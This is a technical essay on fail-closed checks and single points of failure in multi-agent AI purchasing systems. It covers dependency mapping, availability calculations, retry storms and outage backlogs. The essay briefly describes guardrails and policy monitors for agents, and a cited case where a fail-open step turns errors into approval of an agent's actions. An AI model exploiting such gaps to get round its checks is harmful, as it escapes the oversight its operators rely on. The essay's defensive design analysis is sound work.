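# Fail-closed design and single points of failure in multi-agent AI systems

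## Fail-closed design and the parts of a multi-agent system

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide a larger job between them. Each agent is a program in which a large language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out. An organisation that lets agents spend money or change records will normally want something to approve their actions first. Suppose a company runs forty agents that buy its supplies, and every order has to pass one approval service. If that service stops responding, no orders go out, even though the agents' models, their instructions and the suppliers' systems all still work. The failure of one component stops all forty agents because their designers programmed them to wait when they can't get approval.

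A fail-closed system refuses an action when the check on it fails, times out or is out of reach, whereas a fail-open system lets the action proceed. The check may be software or a person, and a checking service is any component whose approval an agent's action needs. Its availability is the share of time, or of requests, in which it gives a usable answer. A reply that arrives after the agents have stopped waiting is not usable, even if the service's status page shows it as running.

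MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes failing open as responding to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available. Designers usually do this to "fail functional" and so save on administration and support, according to the entry. One of its examples is a network switch that runs out of room in its address table and starts to behave like a hub. The network stays up, but it no longer keeps its users' traffic separate, because the switch broadcasts it where an eavesdropper can pick it up.

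Fail-open handling is common in agent software. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program hands part of its logic to a language model. They found fail-open handling at 128 of these places, across 30 of the systems. In one system, a model judges whether a proposed action complies with a security policy, and the program treats an empty reply, an unreadable reply or a failed request as approval. Two later safeguards in the same program would refuse the action on an error, but they never receive the error because the earlier step has already turned it into an ordinary approval. Not all 128 places are safety checks, since the category includes any place where the program substitutes a default for an invalid reply. Only one of the 146 gaps of this kind had its missing check on the path of an attack, but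 we can infer little from this about outages, which can occur without an attacker.

### Three rules with one name

Engineers use "fail-closed" for at least three rules. Under *default deny*, the system refuses anything that no rule expressly permits. Under *deny on fault*, the sense defined above, it refuses an action when the checking service is broken or does not respond. Under *halt on suspicion*, the whole system stops once something looks wrong. A designer can adopt any one of these rules without the others.

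*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, includes default deny among its eight design principles, under the name "fail-safe defaults". The principle, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, because this makes mistakes easier to detect. If a designer leaves an action off a list of permitted actions, the system refuses a legitimate user, who complains, and somebody corrects the list. If the designer lists forbidden actions instead and forgets one, the system allows it, and in normal use nobody notices.

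Some agent designs fail closed and others fail open. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guardrail, a service that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. On one benchmark, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands. It stopped these calls because it had no grounds for allowing them, although nobody had shown them to be harmful. The tools in some agent benchmarks do the opposite. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service tools that deliberately execute any well-formed request, so an agent can cancel a booking against the written policy without triggering an error. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a middle case, in which a monitor outside the agent applies rules about what to block, such as any external message that contains a secret and is marked as carrying tainted data.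 An engine with only rules of this kind permits everything the rule writers failed to foresee.

Saltzer and Schroeder deliberately left out the question of what should happen when the component that holds the list has crashed. A footnote classes the accidental failure of components as a matter of "reliability", outside the scope of protection. They do list unauthorised denial of use as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside the unauthorised release and modification of information. By that standard, an attacker who knocks out the approval service of a fail-closed system has violated its security for all forty agents at once. They called a mistaken refusal safe because somebody would detect it quickly. That reason is weaker when the system is refusing everything than when one entry is missing from a list, because detecting the problem does not restore the service.

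Working equipment can also follow one rule without the other. A firewall can allow only listed traffic but pass everything when it crashes, which combines default deny with failing open. A mail filter can deliver every message that matches no blocklist but hold all mail while the filter is down, which combines default allow with failing closed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an official control for deny on fault, which myctrl.tools reproduces in *SC-7(18) Fail Secure*. It requires that the failure of a boundary device, such as a firewall or gateway, not leave the system in an unsecure state. NIST wrote the control for information crossing the edge of a network. An agent's payment crossing into a bank's system is a fair analogy, but the control doesn't address how long the payment may wait.

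A system that denies on fault needs to distinguish "no answer" from "no". In *AGM* (2026), which concerns robots, verification runs on a separate machine, and a service fault returns a special marker instead of a verdict. The controller then holds and retries after a pause, and it never infers a verdict from a failed query. The runtime studied in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) accepts a task as complete only after it passes verification, and otherwise marks it "blocked". Its records include seven blocked cases from production, but all give the same generic reason, so the finer causes are lost. During an outage, an operator reading such records could not tell whether the work was bad or the verifier had failed.

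Halt on suspicion is triggered by an alert about the agents rather than a fault in the check on them. It also stops far more. *Airlock* (2026) tests a narrower response, which isolates the affected part of the system and leaves the rest running. In its developers' own tests, this response blocked every faulty physical action once containment had taken hold and, where the fault had spread densely, preserved 46 percentage points more healthy work than a quarantine of the whole system. A system that halts on suspicion can still fail open, because if the detector crashes, no alert arrives and the agents carry on.

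### Where stopping is safe

Refusing an action protects people only if the action can wait. Trains can usually wait. A cable holds the arm of a semaphore signal in the raised, clear position, and if the cable breaks, the arm falls under its own weight to "stop". The train then halts, and it is in little danger while the signal system behind it is working. An aircraft can't safely stop in flight. Shutting down its engines because a sensor stopped sending data would cause an accident, so aircraft designers rely on duplication instead, with several engines on independent controls and fuel supplies.

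A safe state is a condition in which a system can stay stopped without causing harm. Under another NIST control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, organisations specify in advance the state to which a system will fail. The rationale is that a known safe state helps prevent injury and the destruction of property.

Whether an AI agent has a safe state depends on its job and on when it stops. An unsent purchase order can usually wait an hour, but not a month if the factory runs out of parts in a week. An agent that stops after paying a supplier but before recording the payment has not reached a safe state, because whoever resumes the work may pay again.

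*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by a language model, rejects ordinary mission actions whenever its policy checker throws an error. It tolerates the loss of availability when the gate, the clock or the network is down. It also allows a small set of actions authorised in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a human for help. Releasing force is included because a robot arm that freezes while pressing on something is still unsafe. Designers therefore have to choose between blocking and allowing separately for each action.

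The terms for failure behaviour are easy to misread because their meanings vary between fields. A "fail-safe" door on an escape route unlocks when the power goes, so that people can get out. A door that locks when the power goes is "fail-secure", which is close to what software engineers mean by fail-closed. "Open" is even more confusing. An open electrical circuit breaker has a gap in it, so no current flows. In software, a circuit breaker is a component that stops sending requests to a service after repeated errors, and it is called "open" while it is blocking traffic. An open breaker in front of a guardrail therefore cuts the agents off from the guardrail, and whether they then act (fail open) or not (fail closed) is a separate decision. A design document is safer if it states the whole behaviour, for example "if no verdict arrives within five seconds, do not send the payment".

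### The parts of a multi-agent system

Worker agents do the job itself. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model plus scaffolding, the surrounding software that turns the model's text into actions, feeds observations back to it, connects it to tools and manages its memory. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as looking up a price or sending an order.

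The coordinator, which many developers call an orchestrator, splits the work into tasks, assigns them to workers and collects the results. Reid and colleagues call it "a single point of control" and draw the communication network as a hub with spokes. They say the workers generally cannot see the whole task, which suggests that a worker could not easily take over if the coordinator disappeared. Some systems have no coordinator. In what Reid and colleagues call a swarm, agents divide the work among themselves, and in a distributed task force each agent has its own standing job. These systems still have shared dependencies. All the arrangements Reid and colleagues consider assume common infrastructure and common rules on access and resources, and some component has to enforce those rules.

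The model provider runs the language models, often as an outside company that the agents reach over a network. Without it, a worker cannot propose anything. Other components may depend on it too. A guardrail may use rules or a model, while a policy engine applies explicit written rules, such as spending limits. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into a gate that returns "allow" or "block" in microseconds without calling any language model, and contrasts this with a design in which a model does the verifying. If the model provider stops working, a check that calls a model stops too, but a gate like the one in *NOMOS* can keep running.

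The identity service gives each agent a credential, usually a short-lived token, that proves to other systems which agent is calling and what it may do. The audit log records who did what. It can also act as a check, because many organisations refuse to act without one. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes a control that triggers a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode with limited functions when audit logging fails, unless an alternative log exists. NIST leaves the choice to the organisation and acknowledges that the need to keep essential business running may justify less than a full shutdown.

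Shared memory is the store where agents leave results and notes for one another. The human approver is a person whose consent is required for certain actions. Here, the approver counts as a checking service like the others, and their availability depends on working hours, holidays and the length of the queue.

### The purchasing system

The company in the opening example has 40 worker agents, a coordinator and all the other parts just described. An invented case from Reid and colleagues shows why it has checks. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and a procurement agent, relying on that figure, places rush orders at premium prices for ten times the material the company needs. A spending limit or an attentive buyer could stop those orders. If the checks failed open, the same orders would go straight to the supplier during an outage.

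Every tool call by a worker therefore passes through the same steps:

1. The coordinator confirms that the call belongs to a task it has assigned, and passes it on.
2. The identity service supplies a valid token for the worker.
3. The policy engine compares the call with the company's purchasing rules, such as the list of approved suppliers and the spending limits, and returns a decision.
4. The guardrail, which uses a language model, reads the proposed call in its context and returns a verdict.
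5. The audit log confirms that it has stored a record of the call.

A human must also approve large purchases. Each step is fail-closed, so the call goes ahead only when every step has given a usable answer. If an answer is missing, the worker waits. The wait is a stall if it ends by itself once the missing component returns, and a deadlock if components are waiting for each other in a circle. The workers have no other route to the suppliers or the company's records. Every kind of call needs the same five answers, whether it checks the price of a box of screws or pays an invoice.

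## Finding single points of failure and calculating their effect

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops the whole system. The purchasing system has at least five, because every tool call needs an answer from all five checks. Few real systems come with a list of these components, so a reviewer usually has to build one by working back from the agents' actions to everything those actions depend on. The reviewer needs this list to estimate how often the agents will stop.

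### Tracing what each action needs

The reviewer begins by listing the kinds of action the agents take. The purchasing workers look up prices, read stock records, place and cancel orders, and pay invoices. All of these pass through the same five checks, but a payment also needs a response from the bank's system, and a large order also needs a human approver. Repairs belong on the list too, such as restarting the guardrail or correcting a spending limit. If an engineer needs a token from the identity service to restart it, she can't restart it when it fails.

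For each kind of action, the reviewer follows one real call from the worker's proposal to the finished result and lists every component the action can't finish without. The audit log belongs on the list because the workers wait for its confirmation, but a dashboard that charts the day's spending does not. Logs of real calls are a better source than the design diagram, which may be out of date. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar exercise, task decomposition analysis, in a risk analysis published by the Gradient Institute in Australia. The analyst breaks a plausible workflow into steps and looks for places where one agent's failure could spread or hold up the rest.

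The reviewer then marks the components that several agents share. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, lists some that an attacker inside the infrastructure might control: the coordinator, the store of shared state, the router, the telemetry service and the defences themselves. The list concerns attacks rather than outages, but it is still useful because a component that lets an attacker affect every agent may also be one that every agent needs. Telemetry, the measurements that a system sends out about itself, is easy to miss because, like the audit log, it seems only to record.

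An agent can also be a single point of failure. Reid and colleagues advise looking for capabilities that have no backup, and testing an agent especially thoroughly if no other agent can do its job. If only one purchasing worker can read invoices in Japanese, its failure stops those invoices while the other thirty-nine workers keep running. That worker should go on the map, but ranked well below the guardrail, because its failure stops only one kind of action.

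Finally, the reviewer records what the worker does when a component returns an error, when it doesn't reply in time, and when its reply is malformed, because these failures can have different consequences. According to the technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), business systems received 500 and 529 errors during an outage of Anthropic's Claude models on 2 June 2026. A 500 error indicates a general server fault, while a 529 error indicates overload, which may clear within minutes. A timeout doesn't show what went wrong. If the audit log times out, the worker can't tell whether the log stored the record, and a second attempt may store it twice.

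The code that handles malformed answers needs the closest reading. If a worker treats an unreadable reply from the policy engine as a refusal and drops the order, the system has still failed closed, but it has lost the order instead of delaying it. Reading only the final safeguards is not enough, because in the fail-open program that Weng and colleagues described, those safeguards would have made the system look fail-closed.

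### Dependencies behind the components

Two components with different names may share a dependency. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), a news report on a study of AI outages by the network-measurement company Ookla, lists several layers where a prompt can fail, including the application, the cloud infrastructure, the authentication service and the network routing. A fault in any of them may look to the user like a simple platform outage. The reviewer therefore needs to find out which model provider, cloud region, credentials and configuration files each component on the map uses, and whether components share any of them.

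Suppose the workers and the guardrail in the purchasing system call models from the same provider with the same account key. The coordinator and the policy engine read their settings from one configuration file, the audit log and the shared memory use one database, and everything the company runs itself is in one cloud region. An expired key would then stop both the workers and the guardrail. A misplaced comma in the configuration file could disable the coordinator and the policy engine, which are otherwise unrelated.

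Providers' incident reports contain real examples. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) describes a 78-minute incident on 28 April 2026 that affected six products. Authentication errors affected both Claude Code, a programming agent, and the API, through which other companies' software calls the models. A customer might have mapped the six products as separate services, but they shared an authentication problem.

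The dependency can also belong to another company. In November 2026, Anthropic's connector to Microsoft 365, which lets Claude read mail and calendars, returned errors for many requests over more than 24 hours. Anthropic (2026) attributed this to an incident at Microsoft. If a purchasing worker had read suppliers' emails through such a connector, many of its requests would have failed during that time, even though its model and all five checks were working.

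The search for single points of failure should also cover repair tools. *Anthropic's Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service (2025)* records a shared disruption on 3 October 2025, in which the API and Claude Code were still only partly restored when the chat service came back. If a company ran its agents on the API and its engineers relied on Claude Code to repair them, the disruption would have affected the agents and the repair tool at the same time.

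Some shared dependencies are invisible to customers. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had problems within a few hours. Claude's main incident ran from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC and OpenAI's from about 15:00 to 16:55, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Grok was down from 13:30 until shortly after 17:00, based on the times in Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap*. All three incidents overlapped for more than an hour, so a company that used one service as a backup for another might have had neither during that time.

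Many news reports blamed a Microsoft data-centre region, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's public incident history for the day. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* reported in October, citing USA Today, that OpenAI later attributed its own outage to a routing error. The three outages may have had a common cause or coincided by chance. A reviewer who can't establish whether two providers share infrastructure should write "unknown" on the map, because a blank would suggest they are independent.

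Using the same model for several agents creates another shared dependency, even when the provider has no outage. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for the resulting failure, in which agents built on the same or similar models make the same mistakes on the same inputs. They suggest checking the base models, the fine-tuning data and the wording of the agents' instructions first, then giving every agent the same test cases and measuring how similar the responses are. They also advise reading the answers, because similarly worded answers can rest on different reasoning and the same error can be worded in different ways. For a guardrail, the shared mistake might be a formatting error. If a model update made the guardrail wrap its verdicts in extra text that the workers' software could not read, all forty workers would stop even though the provider's status page showed no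 problem.

Reid and colleagues also recommend deliberately breaking tools and communication channels in simulations, because ordinary runs seldom produce rare failures. They suggest estimating the failure rate in deployment by multiplying the simulated rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation poorly matches the real system. If 1% of simulated runs ended in a halt, a factor of three would give an estimate of 3%. They offer no general way to derive the factor, so the estimate depends on the analyst's judgement.

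Their report does not measure how often any real agent system stops, and it leaves each organisation to decide how severe a failure is and how to treat it. They say there is little data on real-world failures, partly because companies want to protect their reputations. The report is therefore useful for finding dependencies, but calculating their effect requires data from other sources.

### Multiplying the availabilities

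When an action needs every component to answer, and the components fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is the product of the separate availabilities:

A(chain) = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

For example, if the coordinator works 99.95% of the time and the identity service works for 99.99% of that time, both are working 0.9995 × 0.9999, or about 99.94%, of the time. Each further component reduces this figure in the same way.

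Suppose the company's five checks have these availabilities, which are illustrative: coordinator 99.95%, identity service 99.99%, policy engine 99.95%, guardrail 99.5% and audit log 99.9%. Then:

0.9995 × 0.9999 × 0.9995 × 0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9929

The agents can act about 99.29% of the time, which leaves about 62 hours in a year of 8,760 hours when they can't. No single check is down for more than 44 of those hours.

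The guardrail accounts for about 70% of the total downtime. If the company raised the guardrail's availability from 99.5% to 99.9%, the annual downtime would fall from 62 hours to about 27. A perfect identity service would save less than one hour. If the other four checks were perfect and the guardrail stayed at 99.5%, the agents would still be stopped for nearly 44 hours a year.

Independence is a strong assumption, since a shared region or configuration file can make several checks fail together. But when a chain requires every component, the error from assuming independence is limited. Downtime is highest when no two outages overlap, so that their hours add up to 62.2. It is lowest, at 43.8 hours, when every other outage falls within one of the guardrail's. The multiplied figure is close to the upper limit because short outages seldom overlap by chance. Independence matters far more in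 calculations for backup copies, which help only when they fail at different times.

The calculation so far leaves out the workers' own models. Suppose nearly all of the guardrail's downtime comes from outages at its model provider. If the workers use the same provider, they stop during the same hours, and total downtime stays at about 62 hours. If the company moved the workers to a second provider with 99.5% availability and independent outages, the total would rise to about 106 hours, because the agents would then need both providers. Adding a second provider improves availability only if the system can run on either one alone.

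For large purchases, the human approver limits availability more than any other component. An approver who works 40 of the week's 168 hours is available 24% of the time, and improving the guardrail cannot raise that figure. If the company doesn't mind orders waiting overnight, a better measure is the share of requests the approver answers by the purchase's deadline.

The annual total of 62 hours could be a single halt of two and a half days or about 750 halts of five minutes. If failures are randomly spread across calls, a task with ten calls has about a 93% chance of receiving every answer, and a simple retry will fix most of the remaining tasks. If the failures come as long outages, most tasks are unaffected, but a retry doesn't help the tasks that run during an outage.

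Average uptime also does not show how many agents stop together. If each of the forty workers had its own independent checks with the same 99.29% availability, the company would still lose about 2,480 agent-hours a year. At least one worker would be stopped for a quarter of the time, but more than two would be stopped together for only about 0.3% of the time, and the others could take over urgent orders. With shared checks, either all forty workers are stopped or none are. A report of "99.29% average agent uptime" would be correct for both designs, but only the shared design regularly leaves the company unable to buy anything, with work piling up until the checks return.

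### How often AI services fail

The guardrail's illustrative 99.5% availability is close to some of the figures model providers publish. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that the Claude API was available for about 99.05% of the 90 days to late April 2026, with about 20 hours of disruption, and that usual enterprise standards would class this as substandard. Anthropic (2026) put the 90-day figure at 99.17% on 10 June and 99.46% by 26 August. OpenAI's APIs were at 99.94% on 4 September, according to Notebookcheck.

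If the guardrail were exactly as available as its provider and the other four checks stayed the same, the purchasing company's system would be down for about 24 hours a year with OpenAI's 99.94% availability and about 101 hours with the Claude API's 99.05%. Both estimates extrapolate from a single 90-day period, and the Claude API's record shows how much a 90-day figure can change.

A provider's headline uptime figure also depends on what it counts. One snapshot of OpenAI's status page showed 99.26% uptime for ChatGPT as a group of 16 components, although every component had at least 99.55%. Multiplying the 16 component figures gives about 99.21%, so the group figure looks like an estimate of how often all the components worked at once. A customer who needs only one component will usually get higher uptime.

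OpenAI warns that its figures are aggregates across customer tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. The first of Anthropic's two incidents on 3 September affected only one model, Claude Sonnet 5, for 19 minutes. A guardrail built on that model could have failed while components using other models ran normally.

Counts of incidents are even harder to interpret. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), a tally of the entries on OpenAI's status page, found that OpenAI had at least one open incident for 433 of the 744 hours in July 2026, or 58%. OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over a 90-day period that included all of July. Both figures can be right because Pingoru counts incidents of any severity in any OpenAI product, including faults that most customers never notice. International Business Times reported that another monitoring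 service, IsDown, classed only one of 45 OpenAI incidents over 90 days as major and put the median length at just under two hours.

Ookla's study analysed 3.72 million US reports to Downdetector, a website where people report service problems, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. The reports concerned four AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot) and two cloud providers. Ookla counted a day as a major disruption if reports about a service exceeded ten times its normal daily volume. Leading AI platforms had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast.

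Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. The total adds the services' separate counts, so a day on which two services failed would count twice. The rise is large enough to suggest that serious disruptions became more common, at least for Claude, but it doesn't show that AI services in general became eight times less reliable.

A twenty-minute disruption and a ten-hour one can each produce one major disruption day, so the count of days doesn't measure uptime. This probably explains how Claude crossed Ookla's threshold on 39 of 90 days while its API was down for only about 20 hours in a partly overlapping period. Spread evenly over 39 days, those hours would come to about half an hour of disruption a day.

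Reports also depend on how many people use a service and what they think has broken. On 3 September, ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 US reports and Claude at about 1,400, even though Claude's main incident lasted longer. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI had a fault in its usage dashboards and usage API that did not affect requests to its models. Yet more than 80% of the problem reports at the time were about ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*.

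Official status pages can also miss faults. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* described a Monday in November when users reported trouble with OpenAI's services from the afternoon into the night, while OpenAI's status page listed no incident for the day. Status pages can lag behind events and may never record a fault that affects few customers. Early diagnoses can also change. During a disruption on 2 March 2026, Anthropic first said that the API was working as intended and that the problem was with its chat service and login. Just over an hour later, it found that some API functions were failing too, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026).

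The purchasing company should measure the guardrail's availability from its own requests. That figure includes slow replies, malformed answers and faults in the company's own network, all of which a provider's percentage can miss. Until the company has a few months of records, it can reasonably start with the provider's figure and repeat the calculation with a lower one to see how much the result changes.

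### The dependency table for the purchasing system

The table below combines the trace, the hidden dependencies and the illustrative availabilities. The policy engine's handling of malformed replies needs correcting regardless of the engine's availability, because it turns a delay into a lost order.

| Component | Who needs it | What it relies on | On an error or timeout | On a malformed answer | Availability | Hours down a year |
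|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | All 40 workers | Cloud region; configuration file shared with policy engine | Worker waits | Worker waits | 99.95% | 4.4 |
| Identity service | All 40 workers; engineers making repairs | Cloud region | Worker waits; engineers may be locked out | Worker waits | 99.99% | 0.9 |
| Policy engine | All 40 workers | Cloud region; configuration file shared with coordinator | Worker waits | Worker drops the order as refused | 99.95% | 4.4 |
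| Guardrail | All 40 workers | Cloud region; model provider and account key shared with workers | Worker waits | Worker waits | 99.5% | 43.8 |
| Audit log | All 40 workers | Cloud region; database shared with shared memory | Worker waits; a retry after a timeout may duplicate the record | Worker waits | 99.9% | 8.8 |
| **All five checks** | **All 40 workers** | | | | **99.29%** | **62.1** |
| Model provider | All 40 workers; guardrail | Provider's own cloud and login systems (unknown) | No proposals and no verdicts | Worker proposes the call again | Included in guardrail's figure | Included in guardrail's figure |
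| Shared memory | Workers continuing another agent's task | Cloud region; database shared with audit log | Those tasks wait | Those tasks wait | Not yet measured | Not yet measured |
| Human approver | Workers making large purchases | Working hours; identity service for login | Purchase waits | Worker requests a clear decision | 24% of the week | Measure against each purchase's deadline |

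## How one failed check stops the other agents

The guardrail is down for roughly 44 hours a year, and a purchasing worker that needs a verdict during that time has to wait. While it waits, it can hold up workers that have not called the guardrail.

### How the waiting spreads

Suppose the guardrail stops responding at 10:00, just after a worker has sent it an order for bolts. The worker had already locked the stock record for bolts so no other worker could order them at the same time. It keeps the lock because the order may still go through. It also keeps its task slot, its place in the coordinator's list of running tasks.

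A second worker waits for the lock because it needs to correct a figure in the same stock record. A third, which is preparing the weekly order, waits for the second to put the corrected figure in shared memory. An engineer reading the third worker's log would see an agent waiting for a figure, with no mention of the guardrail.

The coordinator keeps assigning tasks and counts every waiting worker as busy. If tasks arrive at 80 a minute and every one gets stuck, all forty workers are busy within half a minute. Stuck tasks can also stop work that doesn't depend on the guardrail. Suppose the company exempts price lookups from the guardrail so that they can continue during an outage. If half of the 80 tasks a minute are orders, the stuck orders will occupy all forty workers within about a minute, leaving none free for lookups.

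Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, ran experiments in which agents of equal rank coordinated through one shared file. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that agents had to lock the file before claiming a task. Some held the lock for too long or didn't release it, and others failed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the figure at one to three and adds that more prompting didn't help. These are a company's informal accounts of its own system, and no checking service had failed, but they suggest that agents get little done when they all need a lock that another agent is holding.

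Cursor also tried sending all finished work through a single "integrator" agent, which checked its quality and merged it. With hundreds of workers, the integrator became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. Cursor could accept a small, steady rate of errors because other agents would soon fix them. A purchasing company has less freedom to remove its guardrail, because a supplier may not return a mistaken payment.

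### Slow answers and quick refusals

A checking service that answers slowly can do more damage than one that immediately refuses every request. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in its handbook on running large online services, gives an example. A group of servers has 1,000 threads, each of which can handle one request at a time. The servers receive 1,000 requests a second and normally answer each in a tenth of a second, so only about 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests begin to hang, and each holds its thread until a deadline of 100 seconds. The hanging requests alone would need 5,000 threads, so 80.4% of all requests now fail.

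Workers can run out in the same way. Suppose the purchasing workers make 80 calls a minute and each call normally takes 15 seconds, which keeps 20 of the 40 workers busy. If 5% of the calls hang and workers wait ten minutes before giving up, the four hanging calls a minute would eventually occupy 40 workers. The normal calls need another 19, so the company would need 59 workers. With only 40, it could keep up with about two-thirds of its work. With a 30-second timeout, the hanging calls would occupy only two workers, and if those calls returned an error immediately, they would occupy almost none.

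An immediate error is still fail-closed behaviour, because the order doesn't go out. But it lets the worker release its lock and return the task to the coordinator, marked as unchecked. The coordinator can then hold the order until the guardrail recovers and give the worker another task.

Google advises against timeouts that are several orders of magnitude longer than the average response, but warns that a short timeout can make requests that need more processing fail every time. A guardrail that uses a language model may need two seconds to check an order of screws and forty to check a long contract. With a 30-second timeout, the contract would never pass, however often the worker retried. The company should set the timeout using the full spread of its recorded verdict times, because an average doesn't show the long contracts or the calls that hang.

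### The backlog after an outage

Work doesn't return to normal as soon as the guardrail does. Suppose tasks arrive at 80 a minute, each task needs one verdict, and the guardrail can give 100 verdicts a minute. A ten-minute outage leaves 80 × 10 = 800 tasks waiting. New tasks still arrive at 80 a minute after the guardrail returns, so only 20 of its 100 verdicts a minute reduce the backlog:

800 ÷ (100 − 80) = 40 minutes

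The ten-minute outage therefore delays work over a period of 50 minutes. If the company handles tasks in order of arrival, the first task to arrive during the outage waits ten minutes and the last waits eight. The delay then shrinks steadily until the backlog is gone. About 4,000 tasks run late, by five minutes on average. A backlog can form in the same way when people do the checking, as happened with requests from Waymo's robotaxis during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

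Recovery time depends mostly on spare capacity. If tasks arrived at 95 a minute, the same outage would leave 950 waiting, and clearing them would take 190 minutes. Tasks run late for a period equal to the length of the outage divided by the spare fraction of capacity, which is 10 ÷ 0.2, or 50 minutes, in the original example. If the purchasing system's whole chain of checks has 20% spare capacity and tasks arrive steadily day and night, its 62 hours of downtime a year cause tasks to run late for about 310 hours.

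Only some of the 800 tasks are in the guardrail's own queue. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, distinguish closed systems from open ones. In a closed system, a fixed number of users each wait for a reply before sending another request, so 40 users can never have more than 40 requests waiting or in progress. In an open system, requests arrive whether or not earlier ones have finished, so there is no upper limit.

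If each of the forty workers sends one request and waits for the decision, the guardrail's queue is closed, so after an outage of any length it holds at most 40 requests, which the guardrail can clear in 24 seconds. The other tasks wait at the coordinator, whose queue is open because warehouses keep sending tasks whether or not the workers are free. If the workers chose their own next purchase, and only after finishing the last one, the company would lose ten minutes of work but no backlog would form anywhere.

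A load test can mislead if it uses the wrong kind of system. Schroeder and colleagues found that at the same load, the average response time in an open system can be ten or more times that in a closed one. In the essay *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*, Brooker (2023), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes a simulation in which a closed test underestimates the slowest 1% of response times by a factor of at least 25. A test with forty simulated workers, each waiting for its verdict, would therefore be a poor guide to delays when the warehouses determine how fast requests arrive.

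### Retries that keep the queue full

The limit of 40 requests holds only while each worker has one request in the queue. Suppose each worker times out after 30 seconds and resends its request, but the guardrail's queue keeps the old one. Forty workers then add 80 requests a minute, so a ten-minute outage leaves 800 requests in the queue. Workers are still waiting for answers to at most 40 of them.

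When the guardrail returns, it works through the old requests in order. The workers ignore the late verdicts and keep sending 80 new requests a minute, so the queue shrinks by only 20 a minute. A new request can get its verdict within 30 seconds only when fewer than 50 others are ahead of it. The queue takes more than 37 minutes to get that short, compared with 24 seconds if the workers had waited instead of retrying. If the workers retried every 20 seconds, they would send 120 requests a minute to a service that can handle 100. The queue would then keep growing even with the guardrail running, and no worker would get a verdict in time.

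Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) study this kind of halt in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. A metastable failure is bad behaviour that sustains itself after the shock that started it ends. In their model, a server can handle 35 requests per time step, clients send 30, and each client retries every four steps until it gets an answer. The system recovers from a short surge in demand, but after a long enough surge the backlog grows without limit even though demand has returned to 30, because the server spends its time on repeats of requests it has already answered. The failure comes from combining two behaviours that are sensible on their own, since a client should retry a lost request and a server should answer what it receives.

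A cap on retries may not be enough. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. The researchers raised arrivals to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then returned them to normal. The queue was still full 600 seconds later. With about 100 requests in the queue, a new request waits about ten seconds, just longer than the clients' timeout, so clients retry nearly every request. Without retries, the queue would have drained in time proportional to its length. Cutting arrivals to 8 a second let the server recover quickly, which suggests that the purchasing company's coordinator should release its backlog gradually after an outage.

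Brooker shows that a few slow requests can overload a server when clients retry, even without an outage or a surge in traffic. His simulated server is busy only 80% of the time and answers most requests in a tenth of a millisecond, but one in a thousand takes ten milliseconds. When clients retry after 15 milliseconds, the queue grows without bound.

Such failures also occur outside simulations. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, in which retries were the most common sustaining cause and contributed to more than half of the incidents. The study covered conventional online services, but agents create the same conditions when they automatically retry requests to a shared service.

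Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. In Google's example, three layers each try a request four times, so one user action can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on an overloaded database. In the purchasing system, the layers might be the coordinator, the worker and the software library that sends the worker's calls. A reviewer who reads only the worker's code would find only four of the 64 attempts.

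The company can reduce this load by allowing retries in only one layer and lengthening the wait after each failure, with some randomness so that forty workers don't all retry at once. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that longer waits of this kind removed the failure from their model. They prefer to have the server handle original requests before retries, for example through separate queues, because this avoids the extra delay. The guardrail should also discard any request whose deadline has passed, since nobody will use the verdict.

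### Stalls and deadlocks

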